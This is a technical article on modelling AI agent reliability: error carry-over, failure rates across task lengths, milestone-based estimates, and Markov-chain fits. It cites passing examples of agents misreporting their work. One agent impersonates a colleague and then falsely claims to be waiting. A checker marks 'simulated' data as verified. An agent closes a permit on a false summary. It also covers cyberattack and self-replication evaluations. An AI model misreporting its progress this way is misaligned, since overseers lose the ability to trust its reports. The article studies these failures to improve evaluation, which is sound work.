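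We found no published phased-mission model of an AI agent, but our search covered only preprints and returned eight results, so one may exist elsewhere. The closest result was *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which proposes a reliability framework for long agent tasks. It defines a task by its workspace, available tools, subtasks and expected number of steps, among other things, and uses a program to score the final workspace from 0 to 1.

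The subtasks could become phases, and the workspace carries files and data from one to the next. But the framework's definition of a task doesn't divide the workspace into components that can work or fail. It weights each subtask by importance. A phased-mission model would also need a rule for which components each subtask requires.

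## Do agents' errors carry over, and do agents fail at a steady rate?

A phased-mission model of a spacecraft assumes that a failed component stays failed, and usually that a working one fails at a constant rate. Neither assumption necessarily holds for agents. If an agent's mistakes disappeared as soon as the model produced its next answer, there would be no latent failures to track. If the failure rate rises or falls during a run, results on short tasks are poor predictors of results on long ones.

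### Mistakes that stay in the run

An agent in a simulated software company has to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the address of a code repository, then copy the code and start a server. The agent is logged in to the company chat as an administrator and changes the name on its own account to "Alex Turner". It then sends the question to a different colleague and spends the remaining 81 turns reporting that it is waiting for a reply.

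In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) use this run to show how a mistake can persist. (A different group, whose first author is also named Wang, built the HORIZON benchmark.) The agent's context contained the false belief that it had asked Alex, and every later turn relied on it.

To measure how such errors spread, they studied 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, in which several agents share a task. Claude, an AI model, read each run in full and recorded the earliest error that contributed to the final failure. The median error came 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap before the failure became visible was 67% of the run's length. Wrong decisions made up 42% of the errors, and invented facts or results made up another 26%.

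In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on that evidence in only seven. In 41 runs no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms in question as verified.

Wang and colleagues also found that no response completely removed the error. We can infer little from this about how often agents recover, because the study covers only failed runs and follows an error that led to each failure, which excludes any error the agent fully corrected. Even in these runs, agents did correct some other errors. Human annotators had already marked a decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and in 11 of those they chose an earlier step than Claude did. Most of these earlier steps were real errors that the agent repaired before a different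 error caused the run to fail. An estimate of carry-over would also need successful runs, to show what share of early errors end in failure.

Some of the runs might have failed even without the earlier error. In 16 of the 29 runs by one of the systems, Magentic-One, no agent wrote the final answer. A content filter at the model's provider blocked a call, the system crashed, and the harness then printed a final answer anyway.

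Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, give an example of an error that causes harm one turn later. They placed 12 models in simulated jobs, where another model played a user who pressed them to break the rules. In one job, an agent handles a building permit while a fire-safety inspection is still pending. It reads the inspection records on its first turn, writes a summary on its second stating that it found nothing to block the permit, and moves the permit to final closeout on its third. The false summary is a latent failure until the agent changes the permit's status. But the user demanded faster progress on every turn, so new pressure may have contributed as much to the last step as the earlier summary did.

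Jia and colleagues examined 170 unsafe runs and found that 93 of them (55%) first went wrong on the first or second turn. If these runs come from the main test, where runs last at most four turns, that share is close to what a steady failure rate would produce, so it may not mean that agents are more likely to fail early. With a steady 15% chance of unsafe behaviour per turn, 48% of four-turn runs would be unsafe, close to the 47% average that Jia and colleagues report, and 58% of the unsafe runs would first go wrong in the first two turns.

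The 170 runs are also unevenly spread across models, and models differ greatly in how early their runs go wrong. Fifty of the runs come from Llama-3.3-70B. Nine of ten unsafe runs by Doubao-Seed-1.6 went wrong early, compared with none of ten by Gemini-3-Flash-Preview.

### Does one error cause the next?

Errors can cluster in the same runs without causing one another, because harder tasks produce more errors. Wang and colleagues cite an early result for GPT-4 with a coding harness called SWE-agent, in which edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Harder tasks could explain this drop, so it doesn't show that the failed edit confused the model.

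An invented example shows how task difficulty could produce a similar drop. Suppose 82% of edits are easy and succeed 99% of the time, while the other 18% are hard and succeed 51% of the time. Failing an edit doesn't change its chance of success on the next attempt. The success rate is 90% on the first attempt and 55% after a failure, because most of the edits that fail are hard.

The same problem affects attempts to predict failure from the early part of a run. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the reported accuracy of these predictions comes almost entirely from comparing runs of different tasks. Among runs of the same task, early predictions are barely better than chance. This suggests that much of what looks like an early warning is a sign of a hard task, though it doesn't rule out carry-over.

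Two of the larger studies in Wang and colleagues' review report findings consistent with errors carrying over. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) covers 2,518 runs and found that agents often failed to recover from a first mistake and rarely caught their own errors. *Failure as a Process* (2026) covers 1,794 runs by coding agents and found that errors typically began early but showed their effects much later. Both findings need caution because neither study assigned errors at random, so the runs with early errors may have had harder tasks.

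*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect by comparing repeated runs of the same model on the same task. If an agent made a tool call outside the usual sequence for that task, its next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual too. Wang and colleagues accept this as causal evidence because task difficulty can't explain a difference between runs of the same task. But an unexpected tool response could cause two unusual calls in a row. An unusual call also isn't necessarily a mistake, and the result doesn't show how many do harm, since an agent that has left the usual sequence may need several more unusual calls to finish the task another way.

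The clearest test of whether errors carry over is to insert them deliberately. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues gave models the plan and all the knowledge they needed, so that the models only had to carry out the steps. When they put wrong answers into the record of a model's earlier work, its accuracy on later steps fell. Task difficulty can't explain the drop, because the experimenters chose where the errors went.

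Sinha and colleagues found that larger models also became less accurate after seeing their own mistakes, but that models trained to reason at length before answering largely avoided this. Current agents mostly use such reasoning models, so the experiment doesn't show that current agents have this problem. Their errors can still carry over through saved work. If an earlier step left a wrong number in a file, even a model that reasons perfectly will get the wrong total, because it has no reason to suspect the number.

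Inserted errors don't always persist. According to Wang and colleagues, *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) tested 4,300 agent runs with randomly corrupted model weights. The agents often recovered and completed the task, but used more resources. Errors inserted into messages between agents were more serious. Across 29,000 runs in *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), 21% of the resulting failures gave no immediate sign.

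These experiments show that an agent's errors can carry over, but that a model that treats every error as permanent would be too pessimistic. The wrong number in the file behaves like a broken part until something corrects it.

Agents also carry useful work forward, so clearing their history doesn't reliably prevent errors. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, gave nine models sequences of operations, such as updates to account balances, with either the full history or a shortened one. Each doubling in the number of operations reduced the odds of success by about 36% with the full history and about 50% with the shortened one. Shortening the history seems to have removed information the models needed along with anything that might have misled them.

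Giving the agent a notebook didn't help either. *Beyond pass@1* tested ten models with and without a place to write notes, which they then saw on every turn. On tasks that take a person more than half an hour, the notes made six models perform worse and had little effect on the other four.

### The half-life of an agent

If an agent fails at a steady rate, a single number describes its reliability on tasks of any length. Suppose the chance of failure at each step is p. The agent completes n steps with probability

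(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.01, the chance of success falls to one half at 69 steps. Another 69 steps halve it to one quarter. The agent's half-life is the number of steps that halves its chance of success. If we measure in time instead of steps, the chance of success is e^(−λt), as for hardware with a constant failure rate λ, and the half-life is 0.693/λ.

An agent with a half-life of one hour has a 25% chance of success on a two-hour task. It is 90% reliable only on tasks of up to nine minutes, and 99% reliable only on tasks of up to 52 seconds.

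The philosopher Toby Ord proposed this model for AI agents in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He used data from METR, a research organisation that gives agents tasks of different lengths, measured by how long each task takes a person. METR estimates the task length at which each agent succeeds half the time and calls this the agent's time horizon. Ord found that a constant failure rate per minute of human time explained the data well.

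In February 2026, he changed his mind. According to Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Ord now concluded that agents probably don't have a half-life and that "their hazard rates systematically decline as the task goes on". The change followed analyses that fitted the data with a Weibull curve, which replaces the constant-rate formula with

e^(−(t/s)^κ)

Here s sets the time scale, and κ (kappa) sets the shape. The failure rate is constant if κ is 1, rises if κ is above 1, and falls if κ is below 1. In a January 2026 blog post, Fergus Hamilton estimated κ at between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best AI models and about 0.37 for people. If κ is 0.7, an agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks will succeed on 32% of two-hour tasks, compared with 25% at a constant failure rate.

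### How a mixture of tasks can produce a falling rate

A curve can show a falling failure rate even if the rate doesn't fall during any single task. Suppose that half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a constant 1% chance of failure at each step, and half are hard, with a constant 10% chance.

| Steps completed | Runs still going | Share of those runs on hard tasks | Average chance of failure at the next step |
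|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 5.5% |
| 10 | 63% | 28% | 3.5% |
| 20 | 47% | 13% | 2.2% |
| 40 | 34% | 2% | 1.2% |

The average failure rate falls because runs on hard tasks fail first, not because any agent becomes more reliable. After 40 steps, nearly all the remaining runs are on easy tasks, so the average is close to 1%.

Mistaking this effect for real improvement could lead to a bad decision, because a phased-mission model built on the pooled rate would make the later phases of a hard task look much safer than they are. An agent that has completed 20 steps of a hard task has a 12% chance of completing 20 more. The chance calculated from the pooled figures is 73%, since 47% of runs reach step 20 and 34% reach step 40.

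Ord had mentioned this effect in a footnote to his 2025 proposal. Zhao shows that it alone can explain the falling rate in any Weibull curve with κ below 1, and in many of the curves METR fits. He also shows that the same curve could arise even if the rate rises within every task, provided the tasks differ enough. METR's usual curve comes from tasks of many lengths, and no task appears at two lengths. Measuring the curve more precisely therefore can't settle whether the rate changes within a task.

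### What repeated runs can show

Zhao's solution is to check how often two runs of the same task both succeed. In the invented example, 47% of runs complete a 20-step task. Two runs both succeed 67% of the time on an easy task and 1.5% of the time on a hard one, for an average of 34%. A single 40-step run also succeeds 34% of the time because, at a steady failure rate, it carries the same total risk as two 20-step runs.

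Other explanations fit the same success rates at 20 and 40 steps but give different results for pairs:

| Explanation of the success rates | Failure rate within a task | Chance that both 20-step runs succeed |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks are equally hard | Falls | 22% |
| Half are easy and half are hard | Constant | 34% |
| Each task has a fixed step at which every run fails | Jumps from zero to certainty | 47% |

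If all tasks are equally hard, success in one run doesn't change the chance of success in the next, so the chance of two successes is 0.47 squared. If each task has a fixed point at which the agent fails, both runs always give the same result. When repeated runs agree more often, the tasks must differ more, and the overall curve reflects less of what happens inside a task.

For the general case, Zhao plots the chance of one success and the chance of two successes against task length. If the failure rate is constant within tasks, the two-success curve reaches any given level at half the length where the one-success curve reaches it. If the failure rate falls within tasks, the two-success curve reaches that level at less than half the length, and if the rate rises, at more than half.

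METR has published the results of individual runs, so Zhao could test this on two releases of its data. The older release has 170 tasks and the newer one 228, with some tasks and runs in both. None of the main analyses found clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. For the strongest models, which have time horizons of at least 100 minutes, the evidence often pointed to a rising rate:

| Analysis | Older release | Newer release |
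|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 models | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from separate batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks that METR had timed people doing | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

(Each entry counts the models whose 95% interval lies entirely on the side of a rising rate.)

The analysis of separate batches matters because runs launched together may fail together for reasons unrelated to the task, such as a server fault. Their outcomes would then agree more often, making the rate appear to rise. Zhao treats runs that started more than an hour apart as separate batches, which removes this problem, but the result could still be wrong if, for example, METR repeated hard tasks more often than easy ones.

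The last row of the table is harder to dismiss. The newer release shows no clear rise among tasks with measured human times or among tasks with estimated ones. Zhao suggests that differences between the kinds of task or errors in the human times may be responsible, but hasn't identified the cause.

*The reliability gap* (Merlet Echavarría, 2026) analysed the same data with groups of four runs. If the failure rate were constant, the task length at which all four runs succeed half the time should be a quarter of the single-run horizon. According to Zhao, it was shorter than the single-run horizon by a factor of only about 2.3 or 2.4, which again points to a rising failure rate. Because the data are the same, this is more a check on the method than new evidence.

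Zhao's conclusion that the rate rises during a task also assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. But long tasks may be harder from the start. In *Beyond pass@1*, GLM-4.5 Air stopped before completing even the first subtask in 1% of runs on the shortest tasks and 25% on the longest. For DeepSeek V3, the share rose from 2% to 11%. *Beyond pass@1* treats these increases as a sign that errors lead to further errors, but a simpler explanation is that the first subtask of a long task is harder.

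Zhao accepts that METR's data can't separate a failure rate that rises during a task from difficulty that grows faster than the time humans need. But the data do rule out inferring from a falling curve that an agent becomes less likely to fail once it has got through the early steps.

### The same task at several lengths

An experimenter can separate the two explanations by making a task longer without changing what each step involves. In one of Mittal's tasks, an agent has to follow a hidden chain of items, each of which reveals only the next. Mittal varies the length of the chain.

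If an agent fails at a constant rate per link, its success rate on 16 links should be the square of its success rate on 8. A mixture of easy and hard chains can only raise it above the square, because the runs that survive the first 8 links are more likely to be on easy chains. A mixture can't explain a success rate clearly below the square, so the failure rate must rise.

| Model | Success on 8 links | The square of that rate | Success on 16 links |
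|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

The published rates are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 runs for each entry. DeepSeek-V3's shortfall could therefore be chance, but those of Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B are probably too large to be. Between 4 and 8 links, seven of the nine models fell below the square, which is good evidence that the failure rate rises on this task. It doesn't show why, and a limit in the harness that only long chains reach would produce the same pattern. The models are well behind the best ones now available.

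Mittal's main argument for an accelerating failure rate is weaker. On the longer runs, average step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last third. But this average seems to include steps taken after the agent has made an error. If one error makes every later step wrong, accuracy will fall even when the chance of a first error is constant. With a 3% chance of a first error at each step, for example, average accuracy in a 30-step run falls from 85% in the first ten steps to 46% in the last ten. To find the failure rate, Mittal would have to count, at each step, only the runs with no earlier errors.

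There is a similar problem with the figure Mittal gives for the reliability of a single step, 0.61. He uses it to predict a success rate of 0.42 on tasks of 8 steps, but 0.61 to the eighth power is only 0.02. The other predictions don't fit either:

| Steps | Mittal's prediction | 0.61 to that power | Constant step reliability that would give the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
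| 30 | 0.30 | 0.0000004 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.24 | Practically zero | 0.99 |

Mittal doesn't explain the calculation. Most likely, 0.61 is an average over many combinations of model and task, and he made a separate prediction for each combination before averaging them. Suppose 42% of the combinations never fail and the rest get each step right 33% of the time. Then the average step reliability is 0.61, and the average success rate on 8 steps is 0.42, as reported.

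If this is right, the predictions are another case of the mixture effect. They imply a failure rate of about 10% per step over the first 8 steps and 0.3% per step between steps 30 and 100. Mittal argues that agents fail faster as a run goes on, but his predicted failure rate falls because the weak combinations drop out. A company whose agent had a step reliability of 0.61 should expect it to complete about 2% of 8-step tasks, not the predicted 42%.

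### When longer tasks are no harder

*Beyond pass@1* also reports success rates by task length, from more than 23,000 runs of ten openly available models on 396 tasks. The averages fall at first and then level off:

| Time a person needs | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 50.5% |
| More than 2 hours | 52.1% |

*Beyond pass@1* claims, based on results from two models, that reliability falls faster than a constant failure rate would predict. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of the shortest tasks. If tasks of 30 minutes to 2 hours involve four times as much work, a constant failure rate predicts success on 0.758⁴, or 33%, of them, but the model succeeded on only 22%. For Mistral Nemo, the paper assumes that 5-to-30-minute tasks involve twice as much work as the shortest ones, and again finds a success rate below the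 prediction.

When we apply the fourfold calculation to all ten models, eight do better than a constant rate predicts, including Mistral Nemo. Some margins are small, such as Kimi K2.5's (78.8% against a predicted 77.7%), but Mistral 24B scored 62.6% against a predicted 29.5%. The results for all ten models therefore don't support the claim, but because of the mixture effect, they don't show a falling rate within tasks either.

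The type of work affects agents' performance more than the length of the task. In software engineering, the weighted share of subtasks that agents completed fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while in document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25.

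This makes human time a poor measure of exposure in a reliability model. A thruster's hours of operation measure how long it is exposed to the risk of failure. An agent is exposed each time it makes a decision or calls a tool, and the number of times it does so is only loosely related to human minutes. A model that uses a failure rate per human minute will overestimate the risk of long document tasks and underestimate the risk of long software tasks.

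### Hidden errors and visible failures

Even when time is measured in the right unit, the failure rate depends on what counts as a failure. Wang and colleagues describe a Markov chain in which a run is clean, contains a hidden error, or has failed. In their example, at each step a clean run has a 3% chance of acquiring an error, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing. We assume here that the agent never repairs an error.

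| Steps completed | Surviving runs that contain a hidden error | Chance of visible failure at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 34% | 1.7% |
| 100 | 57% | 2.8% |

Errors enter clean runs at a steady 3%, but the rate of visible failure starts at zero and rises because a growing share of the surviving runs contain hidden errors. Someone who recorded only whether runs succeeded would see this rise and might look for a reason why the agent gets worse with time, even though it is no more error-prone at step 100 than at step 1.

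A phased-mission model can represent this pattern with constant component failure rates, because it treats component failure and mission failure as separate events. But estimating those rates requires a timeline of each run, because a record of which runs succeeded shows only the visible failures.

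## Do stage success rates predict success on the whole task?

Complete runs of a long agent task are expensive, and if success is rare, hundreds of runs may all fail. Evaluators therefore sometimes test each stage separately and multiply the success rates.

The product is exact under two conditions. Every successful run must pass through every stage in the same order, and each stage's success rate must come from runs in which the agent did the earlier stages itself. For a task with one milestone, which is an intermediate result that the agent has to reach, the formula is

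P(success) = P(milestone) × P(success after reaching the milestone)

Suppose that 70% of runs reach the milestone and 60% of those succeed (all the figures in this example are invented). The product is 0.42. But if 20% of the runs that miss the milestone succeed by another route, the true success rate is

0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48

In the database migration, for instance, an agent might never find the company's transfer tool but still move the records correctly with its own program.

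Breaking the other condition usually makes the product too high. To save time, an evaluator might start the second stage from a correct solution written by a person. The agent's own work may pass the milestone check and still contain hidden errors, so the agent may do better starting from the person's solution. If it succeeds 80% of the time from there, the product is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. The calculation for the two-unit mission had the same problem when it assumed both units work at the start of phase 2.

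The two errors can also cancel out. If the agent succeeded 69% of the time from the person's solution, the product would be 0.48, which is correct even though neither condition holds.

### Estimating rare successes from milestones

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a milestone method in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024) for tasks that agents almost never complete. If an agent completes each half of a two-part task 5% of the time, it completes the whole task once in 400 runs on average, and 100 runs of the whole task have a 78% chance of producing no successes. Running each half 100 times instead should produce about five successes per half, which is enough for a rough estimate.

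*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) compares the method's estimates with the results of complete runs. The comparison used ten short tasks, such as debugging a program or following clues through a series of folders, each with two to eight milestones. GPT-4o attempted six of the tasks and GPT-3.5 the other four, and both models are now far behind the best available.

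For each task, they ran 100 complete attempts and 100 attempts at each milestone. Each attempt at a later milestone continued a randomly chosen attempt that had passed the previous milestone, so the agent always worked from its own history. They graded the complete attempts in two ways. Strict grading required a correct answer at every milestone, in order, while outcome grading required only a correct final answer.

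| Task | Milestone estimate | Complete runs, strict grading | Complete runs, outcome grading | Expert-assisted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modify a program twice | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.030 | 0.008 |
| Work out who gave no gift | 0.317 | 0.380 | 0.480 | 0.017 |
| Follow clues through folders | 0.392 | 0.460 | 0.790 | 0.004 |
| Analyze food sales | 0.769 | 0.730 | 0.950 | 0.055 |
| Calculate volumes of freon | 0.556 | 0.580 | 0.910 | 0.002 |
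| Keep doubling a number | 0.952 | 0.960 | 0.960 | 0.004 |
| Average of all ten tasks | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.03 |

Under strict grading, the milestone estimates were close to the measured success rates, and only one measured rate fell outside its estimate's 97.5% confidence interval. Under outcome grading, seven of the ten measured rates fell outside their intervals, all above the upper limit. Two of the seven were so close to the limit that chance could explain the difference, since a success rate measured over 100 runs is accurate only to within several percentage points. The gaps of more than 30 points for the folder and freon tasks are much too large to be due to chance.

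Both gradings used the same runs, so comparing them shows where the error comes from. On average, 12% of runs gave the right final answer without meeting the milestone requirements, while the milestone estimate was only 2 percentage points below the strict success rate. Multiplication therefore added little error, and nearly all of the underestimate came from runs that the milestones excluded. Some of those runs may have taken another route to the answer, and others may have failed to submit an intermediate answer correctly.

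Højmark and colleagues chose highly sequential tasks, which should have favoured the method, and they expect the problem to be worse on realistic tasks. For example, someone debugging a large program can often fix the faults in several orders, but a list of milestones allows only one.

For tasks where an agent can't pass the milestones alone, Phuong and colleagues proposed adding help from an expert. At each step, the model writes several possible continuations, and the evaluator sorts them from most to least probable according to the model. The expert goes down the list and picks the first one that would make progress. If it is number i on the list, the method multiplies the estimated chance of success by

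1 / (i × (i + 1))

The factor is 1/2 for the first continuation, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. The formula is flawed because this factor is never more than 1/2, so even a trivial step at least halves the estimate. The agent completed the doubling task, which has eight milestones, 96% of the time, but the expert-assisted estimate was 0.004. The formula gives this value if the expert picks the first continuation eight times, since (1/2)⁸ ≈ 0.0039. Adding more easy steps would lower the estimate further without making the task harder.

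### Passing every stage and failing the task

More recent work has found the opposite error, in which a model can do each part of a task but not the whole. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, tested six language models on 354 mathematics problems. Another model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, divided each problem into milestones. The six models attempted each milestone separately. They then attempted the whole problem, first without help, then with a list of the milestones, and finally with the list and all the milestone answers.

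On 33% to 48% of the problems, depending on the model, the model solved every milestone but never the whole problem, even when given the milestone answers. The range fell to between 24% and 37% after Wang and colleagues removed problems with suspected grading errors. On one problem, Qwen3-8B solved both milestones in all eight attempts but failed all eight attempts at the whole problem when given both milestone answers. With the same help, gpt-oss-20b solved the whole problem in six of eight attempts.

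The researchers selected problems that a small model had failed as a whole but could solve in parts, so these percentages don't describe mathematics problems in general. Their test for a milestone was also lenient, since one correct answer in eight attempts was enough. A model that solves each of two milestones 20% of the time would have a 69% chance of passing both tests. But it would get both right in the same attempt only 4% of the time, which gives it a 28% chance of solving the problem in eight attempts. The product of the stage rates may therefore account for some of the failures without help.

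This can't explain why models fail when they already have the milestone answers. A more likely reason is that every problem has one more stage, in which the model combines those answers. The researchers never test this stage alone because its answer is the answer to the whole problem. Multiplying the milestone rates leaves this stage out, which amounts to assuming it always succeeds.

An agent task can have untested stages too. A company might find that its agent writes good migration plans and uses the transfer tool well, then discover that it enters the wrong table names when turning a plan into commands. The models in this study weren't agents, so we don't know how often this happens. In a trial with ten programming problems, the models passed 6.5% of attempts without help, 41.2% with a list of milestones, and 88.8% with working code for the parts, so putting the parts together was evidently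 a smaller obstacle there.

Researchers can design a task so that its step success rates combine to predict success on the whole task. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between pegs one at a time. Every call to the model includes the same strategy, so the researchers know the correct move at each step and the position that step would start from if all earlier moves were right. They can therefore estimate the success rate per step from a random sample of steps, without playing the whole game. The error rate per step changed little as they added disks, so results from short games were a good guide to longer ones.

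Few agent tasks are this regular. Predicting success on very long tasks also requires a very precise estimate of the error rate per step. Without error correction, a 90% chance of completing a million steps correctly requires an error rate of about one in ten million, and a sample of a few thousand steps can't distinguish that from one in a hundred thousand.

### Fitting a Markov chain to an agent's runs

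A Markov chain can include retries and alternative routes that a product of stage rates leaves out. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) presents a program, TraceToChain, that builds such a chain from the records of an agent's runs:

1. It describes each step by features such as the type of tool, whether the step is a retry, and any error code.
2. It groups similar steps into states, such as "plan", "tool call" and "retry".
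3. It counts how often runs move from each state to every other state, to success and to failure, and converts the counts into probabilities. It adds one to each count so that a move missing from a small sample doesn't get a probability of zero.

Success and failure are absorbing states, which means that a run ends when it reaches either of them.

Take an invented chain with two other states. Planning leads to a tool call 90% of the time and to failure 10% of the time. A tool call leads to success 60% of the time, back to planning 30% of the time, and to failure 10% of the time. If x is the chance that a run in the planning state eventually succeeds, then

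x = 0.9 × (0.6 + 0.3 × x)

which gives x = 0.74. The product 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 is only the chance of success within two steps. After four steps, which allow one return to planning, the chance is 0.69.

For larger chains, the probability of success within d steps is

s × (I + Q + Q² + … + Qᵈ⁻¹) × r

Here s contains the probability of starting in each state, I is the identity matrix, Q contains the probabilities of moving between unfinished states, and r contains the probability of moving from each state directly to success.

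A hidden error can break the Markov assumption that only the present state matters, because tool calls that follow good and bad plans may look the same in the records. Suppose that half of the plans are good, and that a tool call succeeds 90% of the time with a good plan and 10% with a bad one. The first call then succeeds 50% of the time, so a Markov chain that uses this rate for every call predicts a 75% chance of success within two calls. The true chance is 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.19 = 59%, because a second call with the same bad plan will probably fail too.

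TraceToChain checks for a poor fit in two ways. It uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the predicted and observed numbers of steps in successful runs. It also uses the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, to check whether a chain that remembers the last two states would be better. The program accepts the original chain only if it passes both checks.

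In tests with simulated runs, the program accepted all 30 sets that came from an ordinary Markov chain and rejected all 15 sets in which the next step depended on the last two states. Those 15 sets failed only the Akaike check. Their step counts looked normal, so an evaluator who checked only how long successful runs take would have missed the problem.

In another test, the program fitted Markov chains to 200 simulated runs for each of seven agent designs and predicted the results of another 200. The predicted success curves were never off by more than 5.3 percentage points. But the simulated runs were also generated by Markov chains, so this shows that the program can recover a chain when there is one. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* does not test the program on records of real agents, and it acknowledges that such agents may not behave like Markov chains. The public records it draws on lack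 the necessary details about individual steps.

Its success rates for named agent designs are not measurements either. One table lists an eventual success rate of 5.8% for ReAct, which alternates reasoning with tool calls. Another lists the chances of moving from each of ReAct's states to success and to failure. Of these moves, between 29% and 51% are to success, depending on the state, so the overall success rate must lie in that range. The two tables evidently describe different chains under the same name.

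Even with real records, the Akaike check might miss a bad plan that does no harm until 30 steps later, because it covers only the previous two steps. The analyst could treat "tool call with a good plan" and "tool call with a bad plan" as separate states, but somebody would have to judge the plans. The chain would then track the condition of a component, as the state-based methods for spacecraft do.

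### Tasks whose success would be the harm

Evaluators sometimes test agents on tasks they hope the agents can't complete. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average.

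The same average can result from different numbers of successful attempts. Ten attempts would average 22 steps if all of them stopped after step 22, with none finishing, or if six finished and four stopped after step 7. In the test, the three complete attempts account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18.

We also can't easily calculate one figure from the other. If we take 22/32, or 69%, as the success rate of each step, we would predict that the agent completes all 32 steps about six times in a million. If we instead assume that the steps come in a fixed order and each is equally likely to stop the attempt, an average of 22 steps implies a 97.6% success rate per step and a 46% completion rate. The observed 30% is compatible with that, but ten attempts are too few to confirm the assumption.

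Completion rates from so few attempts are uncertain. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), AISI first reported 2 completions in 10 attempts for GPT-5.5. In a later post in May, AISI reported 3 in 10 for GPT-5.5 and 6 in 10 for a newer version of Mythos Preview. The difference between 3 and 6 out of 10 could be due to chance, though the newer Mythos Preview also completed a second simulated attack that no model had completed before.

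The results also depend on how much compute the evaluator allows. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the usual limits changes how capable agents appear and how fast they seem to improve. A stage success rate measured under a tight limit may therefore understate how often an attacker with more money to spend would succeed at that stage.

Engineers call a low estimate of a spacecraft's mission reliability conservative because it encourages them to add safety margins. When the mission is an attack by an AI agent, a low estimate makes the agent look safer than it is, and a developer may release it without the safeguards it needs. The error could be large. On the harmless program-editing task in Højmark and colleagues' study, the milestone estimate was 0.1% and the measured success rate was 3%. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about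 10% at the lower rate and 95% at the higher one.

Missing a route is especially serious when the agent never reaches a milestone. In the example with a 0.42 product, the product would then be zero, but 20% of runs would still succeed by the other route. AISI allows for this in RepliBench, a set of tests for skills that an AI system might need to copy itself to other computers without human help. It treats failure on these tests as evidence that a system can't replicate only "under the model we are considering", where "model" means AISI's assumptions about which skills are necessary. It also doesn't claim that a system that passes all the tests could carry out the whole process.

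Even without another route, the implications of an all-failure record depend on what the agent keeps after a failed attempt. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) re-examined one of Phuong and colleagues' tasks, which had four milestones. Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unaided attempts at every milestone. An agent with an 8.8% chance of passing a milestone on each attempt would fail all 40 attempts 2.5% of the time, since 0.912⁴⁰ = 0.025. The record therefore can't exclude this success rate with more than 97.5% confidence.

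Suppose an agent with this ability gets 185 attempts, where each try at a single milestone counts as one attempt. If every failure sends it back to the start, its chance of finishing the task is just under 1%. If it keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes in 185 attempts, and we calculate that its chance of finishing is more than 99.99%. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues find that keeping the chance of finishing below 1% in that case would require a limit of 10 attempts.

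These limits hold only if the agent can't skip a milestone or find another route, and if its chance of passing the next milestone never exceeds the tested rate, whatever has happened before. A rate that is right on average isn't enough. Suppose a certain password works in 10% of campaigns, and an agent passes both of a task's two milestones if it works and neither if it doesn't. Tests with a new password each time would give a 10% success rate for each milestone and a product of 1%, but the agent completes the task in 10% of campaigns.

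Tests that start each milestone from a prepared state can't detect this. An evaluator can reduce the risk by continuing the agent's own successful runs, as Højmark and colleagues did, and by running some complete attempts graded only on the outcome. If any of those attempts succeeds without passing a milestone, the product of the milestone rates can't be relied on as an upper limit.

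## What do error checks, retries and shared causes of failure change?

A spare unit can't help if the system doesn't detect the first unit's failure, or if the same event breaks both. The basic combinatorial methods leave out both possibilities. An agent that checks its work and tries again has the same two weaknesses. The check may miss the mistake, and whatever caused the mistake may also spoil the second attempt.

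### Contained and uncontained faults

Coverage is the probability that a system detects and contains a fault once it has occurred. In the model that Xing and Amari use, every fault has one of three outcomes:

- With probability r, the fault is transient and the component keeps working.
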